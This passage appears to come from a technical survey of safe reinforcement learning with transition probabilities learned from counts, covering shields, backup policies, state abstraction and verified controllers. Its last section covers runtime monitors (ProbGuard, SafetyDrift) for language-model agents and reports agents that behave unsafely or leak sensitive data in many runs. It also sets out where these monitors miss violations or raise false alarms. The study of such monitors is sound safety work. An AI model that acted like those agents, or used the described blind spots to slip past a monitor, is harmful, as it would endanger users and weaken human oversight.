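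Starting from 1 causes a further problem if the requirement is to reach a target. In an end component, which the agent can choose never to leave, the estimates can stay at 1 forever, even if the target is outside the component.

### Shields

A shield sits between the agent and its environment and lets a proposed action through only if its estimated risk is low enough. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risks by model checking the safety-relevant part of a known MDP. Their shield blocks an action if its probability of leading to a violation is too far above that of the safest action, which is always available as a fallback. In experiments with Pac-Man and service robots, the shielded agents also needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

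Other shields block any action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. They usually assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after that action. If the robot can choose between "forward" and "dash" at Start, and the shield uses the true probabilities, the risk is 1.2% for "forward" and 0.5 × 6.2% = 3.1% for "dash", so a 2% limit blocks "dash". At the Edge the only action is "recover", which has a risk of 6.2%, so the shield needs a fallback rule there too.

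Even if the shield limits the risk of each action, the risk over a whole episode can exceed that limit. With a limit of 4%, the shield would allow "dash" every time, but a robot that always dashes has a fall risk of 4.76%. This is because the shield calculates the risk of each dash as if the robot will act more safely afterward.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives strict safety guarantees, including during training, provided the safety-relevant dynamics are known. Otherwise, the shield has to be built from data. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) does this by combining exploration with learning an MDP from the agent's recorded runs and building a shield from that MDP.

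### Rebuilding the shield as the counts grow

In August 2026, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the counts, the shield and Q-learning into a single loop. They assume that the possible next states are known but their probabilities are not. With the default settings, the loop works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 episodes, turn the counts into a model and use PRISM to compute the lowest achievable risk over 100 steps after each action.
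2. Allow every action with a risk of at most 5%. If a state has none, allow all actions within 1 percentage point of the safest.
3. On 95% of steps, take the allowed action with the highest Q-value. On the other 5%, take a random action, whether or not the shield allows it.
4. After every step, update the counts and the Q-table.

The paper compares three ways of turning counts into a model. **MAP** (maximum a posteriori) gives a single probability for each transition, after adding a pseudo-count (9 in the experiments) to every possible next state. **PAC** gives Hoeffding intervals and divides a total error probability of 10% among the transitions. **LUI** (linearly updating intervals) starts with a prior range for each transition and gives it the weight of 10 earlier visits. New data pull both ends of the range towards the observed frequency. If the data contradict the prior range, its weight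 drops to 5 visits, so new data change the range faster.

Here is what each would give for the robot's chance of falling during recovery, assuming a prior range of 1% to 99% for LUI and Hoeffding intervals centred on the observed frequency:

| Estimator | No data | 20 attempts, no falls | 210 attempts, 8 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 50% | 24% | 7.5% |
| PAC | 0% to 100% | 0% to 33% | 0% to 14% |
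| LUI | 1% to 99% | 0.2% to 20% | 3.7% to 8.1% |

All three converge to the true probabilities with unlimited visits, but only PAC has a guarantee for finite data. The LUI range looks better in the table because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. After 10,000 recovery attempts, the LUI range would be 0.1 percentage points wide and would contain the true value of 5% only about 18% of the time.

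The PAC guarantee also has a gap, because Brorholt and colleagues divide the error probability among the transitions but not among the updates, and the earlier intervals influence which actions the agent tries next. A shield that is correct throughout training would need intervals from confidence sequences or from a schedule that also divides the error probability among the updates.

An interval leaves open which end the shield should use. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A "robust" shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" one uses the 10% and allows it. The default in the experiments is a robust shield with LUI. It gave these results, averaged over 100 training runs:

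| Environment | States | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Slipping into holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | A rewarding but risky road | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Being dragged into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

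The last column is the risk of the final policy, which PRISM computed from the true model. In most environments, the agent had about as many violations during training as an agent with a shield built from the true probabilities.

The difference from ordinary Q-learning was largest in the gravity environment. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, despite a penalty for every violation, and earned a reward of 30.35. With a shield built from the true probabilities, it was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. The shield built from counts was about as safe as that one, but the agent earned less than half as much reward with it.

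The length of the lookahead, set at 100 steps, strongly affected safety in two environments. At the crossroads, the agent chooses a road and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. In the gravity environment, shortening the lookahead to 6 steps raised the share of unsafe episodes to 47.1%. Lengthening it to 200 steps lowered the share to 1.5%, but the reward fell to 1.24.

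Updating the shield more often did not always help. In the antlion environment, rebuilding it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. In the gravity environment, the same change eliminated unsafe episodes but reduced the reward to −2.32. Each update can also disrupt learning, because the agent has to adapt to a new set of permitted actions.

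### Checking each action against a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy is trained to maximise reward, and the backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Before each step, the program estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state if it takes the proposed action and follows the backup policy from then on. If that risk is above the limit for the step, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

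The combined policy meets the 2% limit for the whole episode if the step limits add up to at most 2%, the backup policy alone would meet the 2% limit from the start, and every check is correct. This holds however unsafe the task policy is. Dividing the 2% equally over 100 steps would allow only 0.02% per step, which usually blocks too much, so Goodall and Belardinelli keep a running budget and subtract only the risk of immediate harm at each step.

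RECREG can run with known transition probabilities, without any model, or with an empirical model. The empirical model uses the plain fractions N(s,a,s')/N(s,a), and its safety guarantee depends on two conditions:

- **A finite horizon.** There must be a number of steps H within which every action that is too risky in the long run already shows a risk above the limit. Six steps are enough to reveal that driving forward exceeds a limit of 1.2%, for example. But for a robot that patrols forever with a one-in-a-billion chance of falling per step, a limit of 1% would need a horizon of about 10 million steps.
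- **Enough visits to every state-action pair.** The proof uses a version of the simulation lemma, so the required number grows with the square of H. In the smallest test environment, with 20 states, H = 5 and the error setting from the experiments, the proof's formula asks for more than 5 billion visits to each pair.

Training runs of the usual length fall far short of that number, so the experiments show how well the method works without the guarantee. The next table gives the share of episodes that violated the requirement over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. Both bridge environments are slippery grids with lava, and the streaming task is to keep a data buffer from running empty.

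| Environment | Limit | Q-learning | Logically-Constrained RL | RECREG with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 100% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.2% |
| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Mini Pac-Man | 1% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 1.6% |

RECREG with counts stayed within the limit in five of the nine tests, or in six with the looser limit that the paper's appendix gives for one of the grids. Three of the four misses were by less than a percentage point. In the worst case, 3.3% of episodes violated the requirement, which is above both versions of the limit.

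An uncertain model can greatly reduce an agent's score, as happened in Mini Pac-Man. The agent has to collect a piece of food while avoiding a ghost, and a perfect score is 1. With the true transition probabilities, RECREG scored 0.995 and violated the requirement in 0.3% of episodes, so the agent can do the task within the safety limit. With probabilities estimated from counts, it scored 0.063, meaning it hardly ever got the food. Exact model checking also slowed training in this 8,124-state environment from about 2,600 steps per second to 250.

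### Practising on small models of dangerous situations

The counterexample-guided method of Ji and Filieri uses the counts to find situations where the agent is likely to violate safety requirements, then trains the agent on those situations in simulation. It does not block any actions.

The agent alternates between the real environment and offline practice. While the agent explores, the program groups the visited states into boxes to build its simplified MDP. The boxes must cover every unsafe state found so far, even if this labels some safe states as unsafe. The program merges similar neighbouring boxes, which keeps the model small and leaves the most detail near known dangers.

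If the agent violates the safety requirement too often, a model checker looks for counterexamples, which are minimal parts of the model in which the risk already exceeds the limit. The program generates several different counterexamples so that the agent learns to avoid more than one route to harm.

Each counterexample then becomes a small practice environment. The program draws the next box at random from the estimated probabilities and picks a matching transition from the agent's records to supply the actual states. The agent updates its Q-values as usual and receives a penalty if it reaches an unsafe state. An attempt ends when the agent reaches an unsafe state or when the records contain no matching transition.

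In preliminary experiments, this cut safety violations during real exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard Q-learning and DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network), and by 29.1% compared with earlier related methods, with comparable rewards. The reduction is useful, but more than half of the violations remained, so the method suits environments where some harm during training is tolerable. The agent learns more from each accident because a single recorded fall can appear in many practice attempts. If the recorded frequencies are misleading, though, the agent practises on the same error many times.

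### The first episodes

All of these methods have the least information at the beginning, when a new agent also behaves most erratically. Plain frequencies can make a dangerous action look safe, because a robot that has not fallen yet gets an estimated risk of zero. Cautious intervals can instead overstate the risk. With Hoeffding intervals, the robot narrowly failed the 2% check even with ten times its original data.

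A point estimate can be the more restrictive choice. Before any data are collected, the MAP estimator's pseudo-counts put the robot's estimated chance of falling at 50%. In the antlion environment, the agent with the MAP shield almost never left the area around its starting point.

The fallback rule of Brorholt and colleagues prevents a standstill, because the shield always allows at least one action. If all actions look equally dangerous, it allows them all. But when the agent has tried only some of the actions, the shield can block a safer one that is still untried. Suppose the robot has dashed 200 times, reaching the Edge half the time, and has never driven forward. With PAC intervals, its worst-case chance of reaching the Edge is about 61% for "dash" and still 100% for "forward". The shield therefore blocks "forward", although it is the safer action.

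Something similar happened in the aircraft environment, where the other plane's random movements took a lot of data to learn and the shield mostly relied on its fallback rule. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and the robust shield kept it on that route because the alternatives were less explored. This helps explain why the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit for single actions.

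The loop includes random actions to break this deadlock. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted them to those the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once it had one acceptable route, and in the antlion and gravity environments it missed better ones. Leaving the random actions unrestricted means the agent ignores the shield on up to one step in 20, even late in training. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually, but have not tested this.

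RECREG with counts has no such protection at the start, when its model is unreliable and its backup policy is untrained. To stop the task policy from repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, the program moves each rejected action's Q-value towards zero, the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. The violation rates in the table above cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they don't measure how much harm the agent did earlier. Goodall and Belardinelli can enforce the limit from the first step when the transition probabilities are known.

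Ji and Filieri treat the whole environment as safe until the agent finds out otherwise, so the agent has no protection the first time it encounters each danger. Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning starts with an equally optimistic estimate, but the agent's actions do not depend on it.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by sampling transitions, learning a model with a stated confidence, and building a shield for the worst case before it trains the agent. If the possible next states are unknown, it also needs a value for p_min, the lower limit on non-zero transition probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues object that gathering data beforehand leaves the data collection itself unprotected. This is not a problem in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone has to decide how it may move before there are any counts.

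## Defining states when the environment is too large to tabulate

The robot on the platform has only four possible states, so its log contains hundreds of visits to the ones that matter. A more realistic robot reports its position, speed and joint angles as decimal numbers, and the same combination of readings almost never occurs twice. If each combination counts as a state, N(s,a) is 1 for nearly every state-action pair in the log and 0 for every pair not in the log.

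An empirical model of such a log can only reproduce the logged episodes, because every recorded state has a single recorded next state, with an estimated probability of 1. The model's average risk is therefore the share of logged episodes that ended in a fall. A new policy soon reaches a state or chooses an action with no data, so the counts can't be reused for it.

### How quickly a grid grows

The simplest remedy is to divide each measurement into intervals and treat each cell of the resulting grid as one state. The next table assumes 10 intervals per measurement, two actions, and 210 visits to each state-action pair. The robot's original log contained the same number of recovery attempts, which was too few to confirm the 2% limit.

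| Measurements | Cells | Visits needed | Time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 42,000 | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.2 million | 23 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 420 million | 97 days |
| 8 | 100 million | 42 billion | 27 years |

Each extra measurement multiplies the work by 10, and even balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem, involves four measurements. With six measurements, halving the width of the intervals multiplies the work by 64. These are low estimates, because they are based on the agent visiting all cells equally often.

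### What merging does to the counts

An abstract state, such as a grid cell, is a group of situations that the model treats as one. Grouping gives each state more data, but the situations in a group may not be equally dangerous.

Suppose the robot can drive along the left or the right side of the platform. On either side, a drive ends at the Dock with probability 0.8 and at the Edge with probability 0.2. Recovery attempts end in a fall 1% of the time at the left edge, which is dry, and 21% of the time at the right edge, which is wet. The program records both edges as a single state, Edge.

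During training, the robot drove on the left 80% of the time. The frequency of falls at the Edge therefore converges to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and the model computes the same risk for every policy:

| Policy | True chance of a fall per recovery | True risk from Start | Risk in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1% | 0.25% | 1.23% |
| 80% left, as in training | 5% | 1.23% | 1.23% |
| Always right | 21% | 4.99% | 1.23% |

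A policy that always drives on the right passes the 2% check with a true risk of 5%. More data makes this worse, because the confidence interval shrinks around 5% and the policy passes with more apparent certainty. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* states more generally that the dynamics of abstract states can depend on the agent's policy. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a range of possible abstract models, each a different weighted average of the original transitions.

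Merging states also undermines the confidence intervals. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with four states. States 1 and 2 form the abstract state A. From state 1 the agent moves to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to C, while from state 2 it moves to B with probability 0.4. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. If the agent starts in state 1, the first two departures from A both lead to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second departure leads to B with probability 0.52 overall, so if the two were independent, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. Hoeffding's inequality and the Weissman bound assume independent outcomes, so their usual proofs no longer apply.

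Starre and colleagues instead use a bound for martingales, which allows each outcome to depend on earlier ones. For the same accuracy, it requires about four times as many visits as the Weissman bound. But it limits only the estimate's distance from the mixture that the agent happened to sample, so in the robot's case it would confirm the 5%.

The remaining error depends on how much the merged situations differ. Suppose the policy chooses the same action in any two of them, and their next-state distributions are within total variation distance d for every action. Then, by the argument behind the simulation lemma, merging changes the risk within H steps by at most H·d, however much data there is. The two edges are 0.20 apart, so this bound reaches 1 at five steps and is useless from then on.

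A safer approach is to give the merged state an interval that covers every situation in it. If the fall probability at the Edge can be anything from 1% to 21%, the worst-case risk from Start is 4.99%, which is a valid upper limit for all three policies. However, the merged counts are not enough to determine how wide this interval has to be.

One option is to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two next states can be relative to the distance between the current ones. Data from a few points in a cell then also provide information about the rest of it. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds interval MDPs from noisy observations in this way, using only an upper limit on the constant. *DARSY* (2026) presents a software tool for this kind of analysis, which previously required substantial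 programming for each new system.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the number of probabilities by estimating each measurement's next value separately. The grid with four measurements then has 40 probabilities per state-action pair instead of up to 10,000. The method requires the measurements to vary independently given the current state and action, and requires a known Lipschitz bound for each. In tests that included a four-dimensional robot, it used up to 23 times less memory than a leading alternative and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points.

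A Lipschitz constant has to come from outside the log, and it doesn't help with abrupt changes. If the platform goes from dry to wet within a millimetre, two almost identical positions can have very different outcomes.

### Testing for merged situations

If the Markov property holds, the frequencies of the next states should not depend on how the agent arrived in the current state. To check this, the program has to store the previous state and action with each transition. For the robot, the previous state alone is not enough, because every visit to the Edge comes from Start. Splitting the 210 recovery attempts by the previous action might give:

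| Previous action | Recovery attempts | Falls | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on the left | 168 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Drive on the right | 42 | 7 | 17% |

If the side made no difference, the right side would account for at least 7 of the 8 falls in only about one log in 18,000. The Edge should therefore become two states. Splitting it leaves less data for each state. With 42 attempts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a fall on the right is 7% to 31%.

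A large model needs thousands of these comparisons, and some will look uneven by chance, so the analyst has to divide the permitted error among them. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a statistical test of the Markov property for this kind of data.

The test finds only differences that the previous step can predict, so states can pass it and still be inadequate. For example, it would miss a wet patch that the robot crossed ten steps earlier. Comparing early and late training, as in the test for a changed environment, can also reveal that a state merges different situations, because a new policy may visit those situations in different proportions.

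### Hand-made states

The iCub team chose its abstract states by hand. A designer who understands the task can keep the model small while still including whatever affects safety, but nothing guarantees the choice is right. The intervals computed from the counts apply to the real robot only if the situations in each abstract state behave alike.

Pathak and colleagues also suggested using U-trees, a method that divides states according to statistics from the agent's experience instead of fixing them in advance. The resulting states are still discrete, so a model checker can use them.

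### Abstractions with proven error bounds

MOSAIC, the method that Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, takes merging into account from the start. It calculates an upper limit on the probability that a neural network controller fails within a fixed number of steps:

1. Divide the possible starting situations into boxes, with a range for each measurement.
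2. Split each box into parts in which the network always chooses the same action.
3. For each part, calculate a new box that contains every situation the action could lead to.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the deadline or until a box overlaps an unsafe region, which counts as a failure.
5. Use a model checker to find the highest failure probability, assuming that the system is always in the worst part of its current box.

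The result is an upper limit that holds for every starting situation in a box. If the limit is too high, MOSAIC can split the box and try again.

The method needs an exact, deterministic model of the environment instead of transition counts. The only randomness comes from faults with known probabilities. In the experiments, each action ran twice by mistake with probability 0.2. An analyst who didn't know this rate could estimate it from counts and, if a higher rate always increased the risk, use the upper end of a confidence interval.

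MOSAIC analysed a pendulum and a pole on a cart for up to seven steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took about 50 minutes.

In the follow-up, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to randomised policies. Even within a small region, a network may choose an action with quite different probabilities, so they use an interval MDP whose intervals cover all of them. They also allow regions with more complicated shapes than boxes. To save time, the program can replace a new region with an earlier, larger one that contains it, at the cost of more merging. Here are some of their results for a bouncing ball, where the agent has to keep it bouncing for 20 steps, and for a car that must not hit the one in front within seven steps:

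| Problem | Shape of regions | Reuses larger regions | Abstract states | Upper limit on risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Rectangles | Yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
| Ball | Rectangles | No | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 |
| Ball | Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Car | Rectangles, coarser | Yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Car | Octagons, finer | No | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |

The third row proves that the ball's true risk is zero, so the 63% comes entirely from merging. The 63% is a valid upper limit, but it is too high to be useful. With merged counts, the same kind of error can make a dangerous policy look safe.

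### Learned world models

Video games and camera images have far too many states for either approach. A world model is a neural network that compresses what the agent has observed into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. It learns from the same experience that would be used for counting, but it can also make predictions for situations that don't exactly match any the agent has encountered.

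Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a world model to estimate risk during training. Before each action, the program simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, and a separate network estimates the risk for another 15 steps. The target is a 90% chance of staying safe. The program adds a margin of 9 percentage points for error, so it accepts the action only if at least 99% of the futures are safe. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

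An earlier version, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), had an error bound only for perfect transition probabilities. The newer paper proves one for a learned model if its next-state distribution is close enough to the true one in every state. With a margin of 0.09 and 30 steps, the total variation distance must be at most 0.003. Even then, 512 samples give only about 75% confidence in each check. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the guarantees to continuous states and actions.

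In a small environment, counting can meet the condition. With four actions and four possible next states, the paper's formula requires trying each relevant action in a state about 11.5 million times for 95% confidence. No such formula exists for a neural network trained on screen images. The compressed description must also have the Markov property, meaning that it preserves everything in the history that affects what happens next.

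In single training runs on five Atari games, the learner with a shield committed 21% to 97% fewer violations than the same learner without one. The predictions were therefore useful for choosing actions. The experiments measured violations and scores but did not test whether a predicted risk of 1% was correct.

A learned model can also have discrete states, so that a model checker can analyse it. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) trains such a model together with a simplified copy of the policy, and uses samples to bound the difference between the model and the real environment. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) takes the same approach and assumes the agent keeps returning to the same states, which is compatible with restarting episodes. The guarantee applies to the simplified copy of the policy, so the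 copy is the one to deploy.

The main practical difference between the approaches is what happens when the states are too coarse:

| Approach | Source of probabilities | Main assumption | Effect of coarse states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made states | Counts | Merged situations behave alike | Wrong risk, possibly too low |
| Proven abstraction | Known environment and fault rates | The environment model is correct | Upper limit too high |
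| Learned world model | Neural network | The network is accurate in every relevant state | Wrong risk, possibly too low |

### ProbGuard and language-model agents

Counting has also reached agents in which a language model chooses the actions, such as a household robot that follows written instructions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that predicts whether such an agent is about to break a safety rule. One of their examples is a household rule that limits any absence from the kitchen to 10 minutes if the stove is on. ProbGuard handles a rule like this as follows:

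1. Break the rule into yes-or-no statements: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, the absence has reached 10 minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a symbolic state.
2. Convert every step of the logged runs into one of these states.
3. Count how often each state followed each other state, add 1 to every transition that is possible according to an expert, and divide by the total. The result is a Markov chain.
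4. Use PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. While the agent is running, raise an alert if that probability falls below a threshold.

In the stove example, 184 transitions began with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off. The agent switched the stove on in 31 of them (17%).

With enough data, ProbGuard has a PAC guarantee for its calculated probability of staying safe. Keeping the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The same guarantee is impractical for driving, because the car stays in the same symbolic state in more than 99.9% of steps, and small errors in the estimated chance of leaving that state can greatly change the calculated long-run risk. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the property that the monitor checks, requires 185 to 1,016 runs.

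The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so none of the tested models has the guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. An error of 10 percentage points would in any case be far too large for a 2% limit.

The proof also has a gap. The algorithm adds runs until the counts meet the requirement and uses the full error probability at every check, the mistake Kueffner and colleagues found in six earlier methods. Its sample-size formula is based on the "Chen bound", which Meggendorfer and colleagues could not confirm.

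The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the threshold made a big difference:

| Alert if the chance of staying safe is below | Warning time | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds | 75% |
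| 70% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds | 100% |

At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds ahead, but at a threshold that also flagged every safe run. The false alarms may have occurred because the chains were learned from scenarios chosen for leading to violations, which would make ordinary driving look more dangerous than it is.

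In the household tests, an agent using GPT-4o-mini without the monitor behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With alerts below 90%, stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it continue reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%.

### What ProbGuard's guarantee leaves out

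The guarantee does not cover errors from merging different situations into one state, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note. In the stove example, with only the three statements above, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the chain gives both the same risk. ProbGuard solves this problem for traffic rules with a deadline by adding a countdown to the state.

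ProbGuard doesn't cover changes in the agent either. It counts moves between states without recording actions, so its probabilities describe the agent and its environment together. The robot's counts separated the two, so they could be reused for a new policy. A new language model, different instructions or an extra tool can change any transition in ProbGuard's chain, and it doesn't update the counts after deployment. ProbGuard's own warnings can also change these transitions, because the logged runs come from an agent that never received any.

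The same applies to changes in the tasks. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a similar chain for a language-model agent doing office work, with five risk levels from "safe" to "violated". In 357 runs, the agent broke the rules in 3% of code debugging tasks, 4% of system administration tasks, 80% of data handling tasks and 100% of research and communication tasks. Across all tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46% from the "mild" level and 30% from the higher "critical" level. The lower level had the higher risk because the "mild" states came disproportionately from communication tasks. In those tasks, the risk from "mild" was 85%, while in debugging and system administration it was below 5% from any level. A single chain for all tasks would be wrong as soon as the mix of tasks changed.

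They also tested the Markov property and found that it did not hold. Given only the current risk level, their model predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and one more raised it to 83.6%. The extra history made no difference to their monitor. On 72 test runs, both versions detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A chain can thus be good enough to rank situations by danger even if its probabilities are not accurate enough to check a limit.

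Some of the recorded violations may not have been real. The program labelled an external message as a leak if the agent had read sensitive data, even if it had removed that data from the message. This again merges a safe situation with a dangerous one, and more runs would not separate them. Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain also has no state for a finished task, so it gives every run a 100% chance of an eventual violation. They therefore rely on the risk within a few steps.

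Some evidence suggests that the probabilities carry over to another language model. The chance of moving directly from "mild" to "violated" was 11.9% with Claude Sonnet and 11.6% with Claude Haiku on the same scenarios. But Haiku had only 19 runs, too few to detect even a fairly large difference. Anyone who replaces the model behind an agent should collect new runs and compare the frequencies before reusing the old chain.
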